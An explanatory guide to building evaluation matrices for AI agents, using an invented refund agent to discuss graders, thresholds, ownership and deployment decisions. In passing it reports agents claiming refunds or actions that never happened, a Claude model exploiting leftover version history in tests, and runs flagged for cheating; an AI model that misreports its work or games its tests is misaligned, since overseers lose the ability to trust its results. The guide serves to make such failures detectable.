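# Evaluation matrices for AI systems: choosing graders, setting thresholds, and deciding whether to deploy

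## What an evaluation matrix is

An evaluation matrix is a table that a team draws up before it tests an AI system. Each row covers one kind of behaviour and lists its test cases, a way of scoring them, a pass mark, a person responsible, and a consequence if the system falls short. Teams use the table to help decide whether a version is good enough to release. Many teams start without one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how far a team can get on manual checks and intuition. Problems tend to come later, when users complain that the system feels worse after a change and the team can only guess whether they are right.

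An invented example makes the format easier to follow. An online shop wants an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools, to handle refund requests. Customers write to it in a chat window. The agent can look up an order, read the shop's refund policy, check a customer's identity, issue a refund of up to $100, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. The team has a version ready and must settle whether to let customers use it. Three rows of its matrix might look like this (all numbers are illustrative):

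| Test category | Task set | Grader | Threshold | Owner | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 200 simulated requests, some that the policy allows and some that it forbids | Code compares the refund records in the database with the expected ones | At least 97% of trials pass | Payments lead | Hold the release, fix the fault, run the row again |
| Refunds to strangers | 100 simulated attempts to get a refund on someone else's order | Code checks that no refund exists | No refund in any trial | Security lead | Block the release, whatever the other rows show |
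| Clear explanations | 150 simulated conversations with confused or annoyed customers | A language model scores the messages against written criteria; staff check a sample | At least 90% of trials pass | Head of customer support | Hold the release while the owner reads the failed conversations |

The test category is the behaviour being evaluated. Giving each category its own row keeps an average from hiding a bad result in one of them. Suppose the agent attempts each of these 450 tasks once, pays refunds to ten of the 100 strangers attempting fraud, and gets everything else right. Its pooled pass rate is 440 out of 450, or 97.8%, even though it fails 10% of the fraud tasks.

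The task set holds the test cases for the row, and the grader is whatever scores the agent's work on them: a program, a language model or a person. The threshold is the result the agent must reach to pass the row. The team sets it before anyone sees a score, because once the agent has scored 95% it is easy to think of reasons why 95% is enough. The owner keeps the test cases up to date and is accountable for the result. The last column states what happens if the agent fails the row. In the second row, a single failure blocks the release however well the agent does elsewhere, which makes that row a hard gate.

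### One task from start to finish

Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. In a task for the first row, a customer could write that her $60 kettle arrived cracked eleven days ago and ask for a refund. The agent succeeds if it checks her identity before paying and her order ends up with exactly one refund of $60. Anthropic's engineers consider a task good when two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. If the shop's policy is vague about delivery charges, one expert might expect a refund of $60 and another $66, so the task needs more work before anyone runs it.

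Each attempt at the task is a trial. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the team runs several trials of each task, say five. A second language model often plays the customer, who has to reply to the agent's questions.

The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Suppose that in the fourth trial the refund tool times out, but the agent writes "your refund is done" anyway. The transcript includes that message, but the outcome is that the shop's database has no refund record. A grader that read only the messages would wrongly pass the trial.

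Checking only the outcome can miss mistakes in how the agent reached it. The database can show a correct $60 refund even if the agent never verified the customer's identity, and only the tool calls in the transcript reveal that. A single task can therefore have several graders. Anthropic gives an illustrative refund task with four. The first checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The second checks for calls to the tools that verify identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The third uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution and followed the policy it had looked up. The fourth enforces a limit of ten turns. The team also has to decide whether to require every grader to pass or to weight the scores and set a threshold for the total. For the kettle refund, requiring every grader to pass makes more sense, since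 a kind message does not make up for a missing refund.

A suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim. For example, a customer-support suite might cover refunds, cancellations and handovers to staff. A row of the matrix can use all or part of a suite.

The word "harness" has two meanings. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the tests. It sets up each trial, records it, applies the graders and adds up the results. The agent harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns its answers.

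The evaluation harness should start each trial from a clean copy of the environment, because data left over from earlier trials can distort the result. If the refund from the first kettle trial is still in the database when the second begins, the agent will see that the customer already has her money and rightly refuse to pay again, but the grader will record a failure. Leftover data can also help the agent. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier trials.

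### Testing the model and testing the system

The language model is one component of the refund agent. The shop's team has also written instructions for it, connected it to tools, and built a retrieval step that finds the relevant page of the refund policy. The agent also has safeguards, such as the $100 limit and a filter on outgoing messages. Together these make up the system that a customer deals with.

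A model can do well when tested alone and still fail as part of a system, or the reverse. A model that reasons well about refunds will still pay out wrongly if the retrieval step gives it last year's policy, while a weaker model cannot issue a $900 refund through a tool that rejects anything over $100. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes how one fault changes with its setting. In a general-purpose model, a fabrication might be a false historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it might be an invented refund policy, and an agent with more autonomy can process the wrong refund or claim an action it never took. The guide accepts public benchmarks as a starting point but warns that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee fitness for deployment, since the model may fail once a developer combines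 it with particular data, tools and safeguards.

It is hard to tell from published scores how much the agent harness, the software around the model, affects the result. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The same model scored 95% after researchers corrected faults in the tasks and grading and moved it to a less restrictive harness. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness, but the gain does show that a score means little without a description of the test set-up.

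The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) allows testers to examine an AI model as a standalone component, but requires them to examine it as part of the whole system, including its interaction with the people who use it. The manual excludes generative AI for now, on the ground that test procedures for it are not yet mature, so it would not cover a refund agent even in military use. The same reasoning still applies to such an agent, because deployment puts a particular combination of parts in front of particular people, and the evidence has to concern that combination.

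The team therefore needs to write down exactly what it tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system under test, such as its name and version, from its operating context, such as its settings, tools and computing budget. The refund team should record both at the top of its table, along with the versions of its instructions and policy documents, because if someone later edits the instructions, the earlier results describe a different system.

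### Where the format comes from

Engineers used tables like this long before anyone tested a language model. NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* lists every "shall" statement in a project's requirements, with its identifier, its source document and whether engineers will verify it by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. This format suits requirements that a product either meets or does not. The refund agent may handle the same request correctly four times and wrongly the fifth, so its table also needs a pass rate.

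The phrase "evaluation matrix" appears in American defence planning. The Defense Acquisition Guidebook's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan* (2013), a template for military programmes, includes a matrix that links a programme's key requirements to measures, test methods and the resources needed to produce the data. Planners add demonstrated values as the programme advances. Elsewhere in the plan, they give each key performance parameter a threshold and a more ambitious objective.

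Defence planners have since paired this matrix with another table, the integrated decision support key. According to a workshop summary, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Model-Based TEMP Strategy & Integrated Decision Support Key* (2023), the evaluation matrix links performance metrics to test data, while the key links a programme's decisions to data. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the key, which sets out the criteria a system must meet before the programme moves on to its next decision. Beers (2024), in *Decision-Supporting Capability Evaluation throughout the Capability Development Lifecycle*, describes the reasoning behind the key, in which planners start from the decision, work out which capabilities they must evaluate to inform it, and only then choose the tests. A team building a matrix for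 an AI system would do well to follow the same order, since it is easy to start with the tests already available and look for a use for them afterwards.

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, 2017), an influential forerunner of the evaluation matrix in machine learning, lists 28 tests in four sections: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with 6, 5 and 4.5 points in three sections and 1 point in monitoring therefore scores 1, which in the rubric means there may be "serious holes in reliability". As with a hard gate, a high score in one section cannot make up for a low score in another.

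Unlike an evaluation matrix, the rubric mostly measures engineering practice, such as whether the team can quickly return to an earlier version of a model. A refund agent could score well on those rows while giving customers bad answers. Breck and colleagues also wrote mainly for systems that learn continuously from labelled data, such as those that predict ad clicks. Their interviews with 36 Google teams still give a fair reason to write checks down. One team didn't realise it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country until the interviewers asked.

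Developers now often test AI agents as part of the software release process. Anthropic's training material for developers shows a test suite that runs whenever someone proposes a change. In its made-up insurance example, one of five checks fails because a customer's name and phone number appear in a log, and the failure blocks the change until someone fixes the problem. AWS's *How do you implement testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks?*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends that low-risk changes pass through automated gates and that high-risk ones go to subject experts and business owners. These arrangements include most of the matrix's columns, though neither company prescribes the table itself.

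No recognised standard appears to define an evaluation matrix for AI systems. The 2013 defence template comes closest, but it was written for weapons and other military equipment. Carro and colleagues find that it is unclear how to carry out AI evaluations at all, and they offer their framework as a description of current practice, not a prescribed format. The matrix is best treated as a working convention, and a team can add or rename columns to suit its product.

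### Scores, passed rows and deployment decisions

A score is a measurement that depends on the tasks and graders as well as on the agent. If the refund team runs its 200 correct-refund tasks five times each and 972 of the 1,000 trials pass, the score is 97.2%. Anthropic describes a simulated flight booking in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic's engineers thought its solution was better for the customer. An airline might well consider the failing grade correct. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing a criterion, the quality that evaluators care about, with the metric they use to quantify it, because people who do so can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one.

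A row passes when its score reaches its threshold. The first row passes at 97.2% because the payments lead set the threshold at 97%. If the lead had chosen 98%, the same score would have failed. A pass therefore depends on a judgement about what the shop can tolerate as well as on the agent's performance.

A deployment decision is a choice to put the system into use for stated users and purposes, made by someone accountable for it. Test results inform that choice but don't settle it. Breck and colleagues point out that even extensive offline testing cannot guarantee good performance in live use, partly because the world changes after the test data is collected. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats exhaustive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. Unpredictable outputs, sensitivity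 to small changes in input and frequent reconfiguration make it harder to generalise from particular tests to a decision.

The shop has to consider its own circumstances as well as the agent. All three rows might pass in the first week of December, when only one member of staff is free to take over difficult conversations. The shop could wait until January, or start with orders under $30. The payments lead, the security lead and the head of customer support each answer for one row of the table, but the shop still has to name the person who decides when and how to deploy.

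## Deciding what to test and who owns it

Suppose the shop names its operations director as the person who will decide on deployment. The team can then plan its matrix backwards from the director's choice, in six steps:

1. State the decision.
2. List the failures that would change it.
3. Turn each failure into a row.
4. Collect tasks for the row.
5. Name an owner.
6. Write down what happens if the row fails.

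### Stating the decision

The shop could ask whether to let customers use this version of the agent from 10 January, for refunds of up to $100 and with two staff members ready to take over, or to have staff keep handling every request. This question specifies the system, users, purpose and alternative, whereas "Is the agent good enough?" is too vague to test. It also rules out some tests, such as programming benchmarks, whose scores can't change the answer because the agent will never write software for a customer.

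Official guidance has a similar starting point. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists its main readers as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators should first document how they will use the results and what capability, or "construct", they want to measure. They should then record whether each benchmark measures that construct directly or is only a proxy. One construct for the refund agent is whether it pays what the shop's policy allows. A public customer-service benchmark is only a proxy for that, because its tasks follow a different policy.

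Comments on the draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's AI centre listed no final version among its announcements, so the document appears to still be a draft. The centre has meanwhile changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In July 2026, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sets out three steps for evaluators to take before running a test. They first decide why they are evaluating. They then define what they want to measure, including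 what to leave out and which components to measure separately. Finally, they check whether the test measures what they defined, a property called construct validity, and explain their choice of tasks and metrics.

These instructions are only partly useful to the refund team. The network wrote them for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and they don't cover evaluating agents, building new tests or interpreting results. The network says many of the practices also apply to agents. The three questions apply well to the team's case, but the team has to work out its own rows, tasks and consequences.

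Guidance for whole systems and products follows a similar order. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation states those objectives before deciding what to measure and how, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. Under the software company GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines*, teams define acceptance criteria, then design the scoring, then create the dataset.

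### GitHub's secret-scanning case

GitHub has a tool that looks for passwords, keys and other credentials left in code by mistake. Some of the strings it flags only resemble credentials, and developers waste time investigating them. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how a team tested a language-model system meant to reduce these false positives. The team started with the product question of whether the system could remove false positives and still catch enough real credentials to be safe.

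Precision and recall capture the trade-off. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real credentials, and recall is the share of real credentials that still produce an alert. Suppose a scanner raises 500 alerts, of which 100 are real and 400 are false. If a model suppresses 380 of the false alerts and two of the real ones, false positives fall by 95% and precision rises from 20% to 83%, while recall falls from 100% to 98%. A model that suppressed every alert would cut false positives by 100%, but recall would fall to 0%.

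GitHub therefore sorted its criteria into three levels. The primary outcome was fewer false positives and better precision. Recall was a safety constraint, because hiding a real credential can do more harm than asking a developer to look at one more alert. A version could advance only if any drop in recall stayed within a range the team had set in advance, which would be a hard gate in an evaluation matrix. Latency, cost, reliability and compatibility with the production system were operational guardrails. The team chose the version that removed the most false positives among those that met the recall requirement and the guardrails.

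The team reran its offline evaluation on stored cases whenever it made a meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the inputs or the surrounding logic. It changed one major thing at a time and recorded the versions used in each run. In a made-up example from GitHub, the baseline has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.78. A new prompt alone gives 0.75 and 0.77, while a new model alone gives 0.74 and 0.80. If the team had tried both changes together first, it could have missed that the prompt slightly lowered recall. Once it knew the effect of each change, it could still combine them.

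GitHub also had to question its data, because a dismissed alert isn't necessarily a false positive. The developer may have replaced the credential, accepted the risk or just wanted to unblock some work. The team advises manual review of important or ambiguous cases. It also kept distracting material in the test inputs, which revealed that the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation about the wrong string. Tidy examples would have hidden this fault. Reviewers sorted errors by likely source, such as the prompt, the input or the label, so that they knew what to fix for each group.

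False positives eventually fell by 95% on the offline dataset, while recall stayed within the permitted range. GitHub says this gave the team enough evidence to begin an online experiment, but did not prove how the system would behave in every production scenario. The 95% figure is hard to judge from outside because GitHub doesn't give the size of the dataset or the permitted drop in recall. If the team tuned the system on the same examples it used for the final measurement, some of the improvement may not carry over to new code.

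### Turning failures into rows

The refund team can sort its criteria the same way. Its primary outcome is the share of requests that the agent settles correctly without staff. Its safety constraints concern money going to the wrong person, and its guardrails include speed and cost.

To find the failures behind these criteria, the team can ask the people who deal with refunds what would make them withdraw the agent. The payments lead might mention wrong amounts, the security lead might mention fraud, and support staff might mention policies the agent made up or customers who couldn't get it to transfer them to a person. A failure gets a row in the matrix if finding it in testing would change the director's decision. The team can log the rest without a threshold. Anthropic's sample refund task does this with the number of tool calls and the amount of text the model processes.

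Research on customer-service agents supports giving refund amounts their own row. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The researchers found this by checking transcripts against fixed constraints, and note that final accuracy scores alone would not have shown it. They also object to accuracy scores that count all failures equally, since some are harmless and others irreversible.

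A failure also needs its own row when a different person would fix it or it calls for a different response. "Handles refunds badly" could mean that the agent paid the wrong amount, skipped the identity check or misstated the policy. The payments lead can't fix all three, and only some of them should block a release.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can push evaluators to test what is easy to score by machine, at the expense of what they care about. For example, code can instantly check whether a ticket is closed, but judging whether the agent told the customer the truth about the policy takes more work. The matrix still needs a row for truthfulness, because a false explanation could change the director's mind.

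### Collecting the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams sometimes put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, a single change often has an effect large enough for a small set to detect. If a fix raises the true pass rate from 50% to 80%, a set of 40 tasks should show about 12 more passes. Later improvements are harder to detect because they are smaller. A rise from 95% to 97% would add less than one pass on the same 40 tasks. A mature agent therefore needs a larger set, as does any row that has to rule out rare failures before a release.

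The refund agent has no live users yet, but the team can still find real failures in the mistakes that came up while developers tried the agent by hand, and in past refund disputes from the support queue. A ticket marked "refunded" doesn't prove that the policy allowed the refund, because a staff member may have paid to calm an angry customer. Someone who knows the policy should decide the expected answer before the ticket becomes a task.

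Anthropic also suggests writing a reference solution for each task, that is, a known answer that passes all the graders. This shows that the task is solvable and that the graders work. If a capable agent fails a task every time over many trials, the task is usually flawed.

The team can invent cases to fill the gaps. Few real customers will have bought two identical kettles, one last week and one last year, but a task about such a customer tests whether the agent refunds the right order. The team should also word the same request in several ways. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, yet failed or acted differently when someone reworded an instruction.

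Tasks should cover cases where a behaviour ought to occur and cases where it ought not to. Anthropic learned this while building tests for web search in its Claude chat app. If a team tests only whether the model searches when it should, it may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team went through many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find a good balance between searching too often and too rarely.

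The refund agent has a similar problem with handing conversations to staff. If 110 of 120 test tasks call for a member of staff, an agent that hands over every conversation passes 92% of the tasks while saving staff no work. With 60 tasks of each kind, it would pass only half. Reporting the two kinds separately is better still, so the team can see whether the agent hands over too much or too little.

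### Capability rows and regression rows

A capability row measures something the agent can't yet do reliably, so its pass rate may start low. A regression row checks that the agent still does what it did before, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. If it drops, something has probably broken. Anthropic reports that Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, regularly runs separate suites for quality and regressions.

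The refund team may want the agent to handle partial refunds on bundled products, for example when one pan in a set of five arrives dented. If the first version passes 35% of those tasks, the shop doesn't need to delay the whole release. The action on failure for this row would be to leave the feature switched off and send bundled orders to staff while the team improves the agent. A drop from 99% to 94% on ordinary refunds is a much better reason to stop the release, even though 94% is the higher score.

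Once the agent passes the bundle tasks consistently, the team can move them into the regression set, which Anthropic describes as capability evaluations graduating. The team then needs new, harder capability tasks, since a set that the agent always passes can't show improvement. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model a single attempt at a coding problem and didn't measure the model's gains on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests.

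### Who writes, maintains, changes and decides

The owner of a row is responsible for its result but doesn't have to do all the work. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to own the shared testing infrastructure while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. It also encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, since the people closest to users are best able to define success. In the shop, an experienced support worker will know more than an engineer about how customers describe a broken kettle.

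Maintaining a grader takes both engineering skill and knowledge of the subject. At Descript, the product team defined the criteria that language models use to grade the agent's work, and people periodically check the grading. The refund team could have an engineer keep the grading code working while the head of customer support decides what counts as a clear explanation. Both should review any change to a grader, because it can alter the score even when the agent stays the same.

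Anthropic's advice doesn't cover who may change a threshold. A sensible rule for the shop is that the row's owner can propose a change, the operations director must approve it, and it applies only to later test runs. Thresholds sometimes need to change. GitLab bases them on what users expect and says it has to wait for feedback before setting them for some new metrics. But if the payments lead could lower the threshold from 97% to 96% just after the agent scored 96.4%, the row would no longer restrict anything.

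The director decides whether to deploy but does not write the tasks or mark the rows as passed, so that the wish to launch on time doesn't influence the evidence. In a very small company, one person may have to do several of these jobs. It then helps to have someone else read a few failed transcripts before the decision.

When nobody owns a row of the matrix, the problem can go unnoticed until something changes. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the tasks. The agent now correctly refuses a customer on day 20, and the grader records a failure. After a few weeks, the engineers get used to that row failing and ignore it. When a later version starts refusing customers on day 10, the row fails as usual and nobody investigates.

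There are other signs that a row has no owner. Staff may rerun a failed row until it passes, without looking for the cause. Two departments may each assume that the other reads the transcripts. The table may list the owner as "the AI team", or the action on failure as "investigate", with no named person and no rule for whether the release can go ahead in the meantime. A simple check is to ask who would act if the row failed tonight. If two people give different answers, or nobody answers, the row has no owner.

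The action on failure should also specify who does what. For example, "Hold the release while the head of customer support reads the failed conversations" assigns the reading to one person and makes clear that the release waits.

### The refund agent's matrix

Here is a full matrix for the shop. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Test category | Task set | Grader | Threshold | Owner | Action on failure |
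|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before any refund | 299 simulated requests that deserve a refund, one trial each | Code reads the log of tool calls and checks that a successful identity check comes before every refund | Hard gate: no failure in 299 trials | Security lead | Block the release, whatever the other rows show |
| Correct refund in the database | 200 simulated requests, half allowed by the policy and half forbidden, five trials each | Code compares the refund records with the expected ones | At least 97% of trials pass | Payments lead | Hold the release, fix the fault, run the row again |
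| Explanation faithful to policy | 200 simulated conversations about what the policy allows, limits or forbids | A language model compares the agent's explanation with the policy; staff check a sample | At least 92% of trials pass | Head of customer support | Hold the release while the owner reads the failed conversations |
| Clear explanations | 150 simulated conversations with confused or annoyed customers | A language model scores the messages against written criteria; staff check a sample | At least 90% of trials pass | Head of customer support | Hold the release while the owner reads the failed conversations |
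| Handover to staff | 60 conversations that need a person and 60 that the agent should finish alone | Code checks whether the agent handed the conversation over | At least 95% handed over in the first group, at most 10% in the second | Head of customer support | Hold the release, revise the instructions, run both groups again |
| Adversarial requests | 100 attempts to get a refund on someone else's order and 100 attempts to get around the policy or the $100 limit | Code checks that no refund exists | Hard gate: no refund in any trial | Security lead | Block the release; add the successful attack to the regression set once fixed |
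| Regression set | 150 tasks that earlier versions passed reliably | The grader that already belongs to each task | At least 99% of trials pass | Engineering lead | Hold the release and find the change that caused the drop |
| Latency | Every reply in the trials above | A timer in the evaluation harness | At least 95% of replies arrive within 8 seconds | Engineering lead | Report to the operations director, who may accept a slower agent or hold the release |

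The first row uses 299 trials because, if none of them fail, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. A refund is due in every trial, so the agent always has a reason to issue one. If it issued refunds in only 259 trials, the team would have only 259 chances to see whether it checks identity first, and would need to run more trials.

The identity row and the adversarial row cover different mistakes. An agent could skip the identity check and still pay the right customer, and the mistake would be visible only in the log of tool calls. In the adversarial tasks, a fraudster might have stolen enough details to pass the check, or a customer might try to split a $250 refund into three smaller ones. The grader for these tasks checks whether the agent paid out any money.

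An agent that refused every refund would pass both of those hard gates but fail the second row, where half of the requests deserve a refund. The matrix therefore needs both safety and usefulness rows, much as GitHub had to consider recall alongside its reduction in false positives.

The handover row needs tasks of varying difficulty. Some should be obvious, such as a customer who mentions a lawyer when the shop's instructions say that staff must handle legal threats. In others, no rule should apply, so the agent has to notice for itself that it can't handle the request. Princeton University researchers found that most agents can't tell which tasks they will complete correctly, so they can't be relied on to ask for help when they need it. An agent that follows every explicit handover rule may still go ahead with a refund it has misunderstood.

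Missing the latency limit has the mildest consequence in the table. GitLab's example limit is three seconds for 95% of responses, but the shop allows eight because the refund agent has to look up an order and read the policy before it answers. A customer who waits ten seconds is annoyed but loses no money, and the director may reasonably accept that delay if staff currently take two days to reply.

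## Matching each test to a grader

Five of the eight rows in the shop's matrix are graded by code alone. Two use a language model, with staff checking a sample, and the regression set keeps the grader each task already had. The team could have chosen differently, for instance by asking a language model whether each refund looked right. The best grader for a row depends on what evidence would settle the question and how often someone has to look at it.

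### Code-based graders

A code-based grader is a program that checks a fixed condition. For the identity row, the program searches the log for a successful identity check on the same customer before each refund. It has to read the result of the check as well as the call. Otherwise, an agent that tried to verify a customer, got an error and issued the refund anyway would pass.

For the correct-refund row, the program should check that the expected refund exists and that nothing else has changed, because an agent could issue the right refund but also cancel the customer's other order by mistake. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking both the records that a task should change and those it should leave alone.

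A code grader takes an engineer some time to write, but then costs almost nothing to run. It also returns the same result for the same record every time, so the team can trace a failure to a particular condition.

Code can use logs to check more than final results. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents without a language model as judge, uses code to check whether an agent stayed within its access rights and whether it could see the evidence it needed. The method relies on recorded actions and ignores the agent's private reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The shop's identity row works the same way.

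Code is a poor way to check meaning. A program that searches for "eligible for a refund" will also find those words in "your order is not eligible for a refund". An engineer can add a rule for "not", but the agent might write "I'm afraid this one falls outside our policy" instead. So the shop doesn't use code to grade its two rows on explanations.

A program can grade the handover row. When choosing the tasks, the head of customer support already decided which conversations were too difficult for the agent, so the program only has to check whether a transfer took place.

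### Model-based graders

A model-based grader is a language model that receives written criteria and some record of the trial, and returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent evaluations measure quality. Graders define it* gives an example of a grader for an agent that answers staff questions about human resources. The grader's instructions include a rule that the agent must not speculate about promotions or disciplinary action. The grader picks one of five labels, one for a pass and four for different kinds of failure. The labels must not overlap and must together cover every case.

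The refund team could use four labels for its row on faithful explanations: "matches the policy", "misstates the policy", "omits a condition that affects this customer" and "cannot tell". Anthropic recommends an option like the last one so that the grading model doesn't invent a verdict when it lacks information. It also suggests grading each quality in a separate model call. If one call graded everything, a polite tone might make a wrong explanation look better.

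A model can grade only what the team shows it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) contrasts a judge that reads only the agent's final answer with one that reads every step. The first judge can't tell when an agent paid a refund without confirming that the customer was eligible, and it is instructed not to fault an answer just because it can't verify a procedural step.

For the faithful-explanation row, the shop should give the grader the policy text along with the conversation. Without it, the grader would have to rely on its general idea of what refund policies say. For the clear-explanations row, the grader needs only the chat messages, because the customer never sees the tool calls.

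The two rows contain 350 conversations. If a model grades each one for three cents (an illustrative price), a full run costs $10.50. A person who needed five minutes for each would take about 29 hours. But the model is slower and more expensive than code, and it may grade the same conversation differently on different days. The team also has to compare the model's verdicts with people's before relying on the model.

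### Human graders

A human grader reads a transcript and scores it, often against the same criteria a model grader uses. People can notice faults that nobody thought to put in the criteria, such as an agent that asks three times for an order number it already has. They also know things that are hard to write down, like which phrases tend to make an angry customer angrier.

Their verdicts vary, however. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review proposed code changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. People had written some of these changes, and the projects had already accepted them. The maintainers, who didn't know where each change came from, approved only about 68% of these previously accepted changes. On average they rated these changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so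 much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally use.

The shop should therefore not treat one employee's verdict on a borderline conversation as the truth. Two people can grade the same sample separately and discuss the cases where they disagree.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR combines all three kinds of grader in its own model evaluations. Tasks have success criteria that a program can check. Language models, keyword searches and people then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. About 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of this review and partly because tasks and infrastructure break.

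### Which grader to try first

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with a language model where necessary, and with people sparingly, to validate the results. This order makes sense for a team that tests often. The correct-refund row has 1,000 trials, and the team may want to rerun them after every change to the agent's instructions. Code can grade them in moments and is unlikely to be the cause if the score drops. People are too slow to grade every run, but a few hours of their time can show whether the automatic graders measure the right thing.

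The order applies only once the team has decided what to measure. A program could easily check whether each explanation links to the refund policy, but a message with the link can still misstate the policy. Microsoft similarly criticises teams that stop at general quality checks and keyword matching. In its experience, the checks most often missing are those for an organisation's own rules. Microsoft sells a tool for writing such checks, but its point applies to a shop whose policy differs from everyone else's.

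Code and the model can sometimes split the grading. Code can compare any dollar amount the agent promises with the amount in the refund record, while the model judges the rest of the explanation.

### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic's engineers advise against requiring an agent to make specific tool calls in a set sequence. They found such tests too rigid because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee. Suppose one version of the refund agent reads the policy before it looks up the order, and another does the reverse. If both pay the right amount and explain it correctly, the shop has no reason to prefer either, but a grader that required the first sequence would fail the second version.

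The identity check is different because the agent's path gives evidence about cases that the team hasn't tested. An agent that skips the check may pay the right customer by luck, but the same behaviour could lead it to pay a thief in the next conversation.

Several studies have looked at how often an AI agent reaches the correct outcome through a faulty process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one example, two agents file identical disputes about an unauthorised bank transaction, but only one gives the customer a notice that US rules require. Code checks matters such as the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model checks the wording. A run passes on process only if it satisfies both. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome but only 13.8%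 also followed the required process, so about four in five of the runs with the right outcome had broken a rule.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same problem on τ-bench, where 27% to 78% of recorded successes involved a violation. They looked for actions that broke the rules, false statements about the policy, and claims of actions the agent never took. A language model did most of this grading, so the figures depend partly on its accuracy.

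High rates like these do not necessarily mean that the agents behaved dangerously. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored perfectly on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation of procedure in 48 of them. But the most common violation across the paper's Claude runs was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which broke the instructions without necessarily affecting the user. A less common violation was doing arithmetic without the required calculator, which is riskier because the answer could be wrong next time.

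The refund team can sort these cases by asking whether it would object to a missing or reordered step even if the outcome were good. It would object to a missing identity check, but not to an unusual order of look-ups. It should also write the rule as a condition instead of a script. For example, "A successful identity check must come before any refund" lets the agent verify the customer at the start of the chat or just before issuing the refund.

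The shop can enforce some of these conditions as well as test them. In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only draft an action, and the surrounding software submits it after the customer confirms the details. The shop could likewise make its refund tool reject any request without a successful identity check. The identity row would still be useful because an engineer might later disable that safeguard by accident.

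### Combining several graders

The team can require every grader to pass, set a threshold for the weighted total of their scores, or, as Anthropic notes, combine the two.

A weighted score can hide a serious failure. In this illustrative trial of the kettle task, the agent does everything well except that it never checks who the customer is:

| Check | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
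| The refund record is correct | 40 | Pass | 40 |
| The explanation follows the policy | 20 | Pass | 20 |
| The customer is told what happens next | 15 | Pass | 15 |
| An identity check came before the refund | 15 | Fail | 0 |
| The conversation took ten turns or fewer | 10 | Pass | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 85 |

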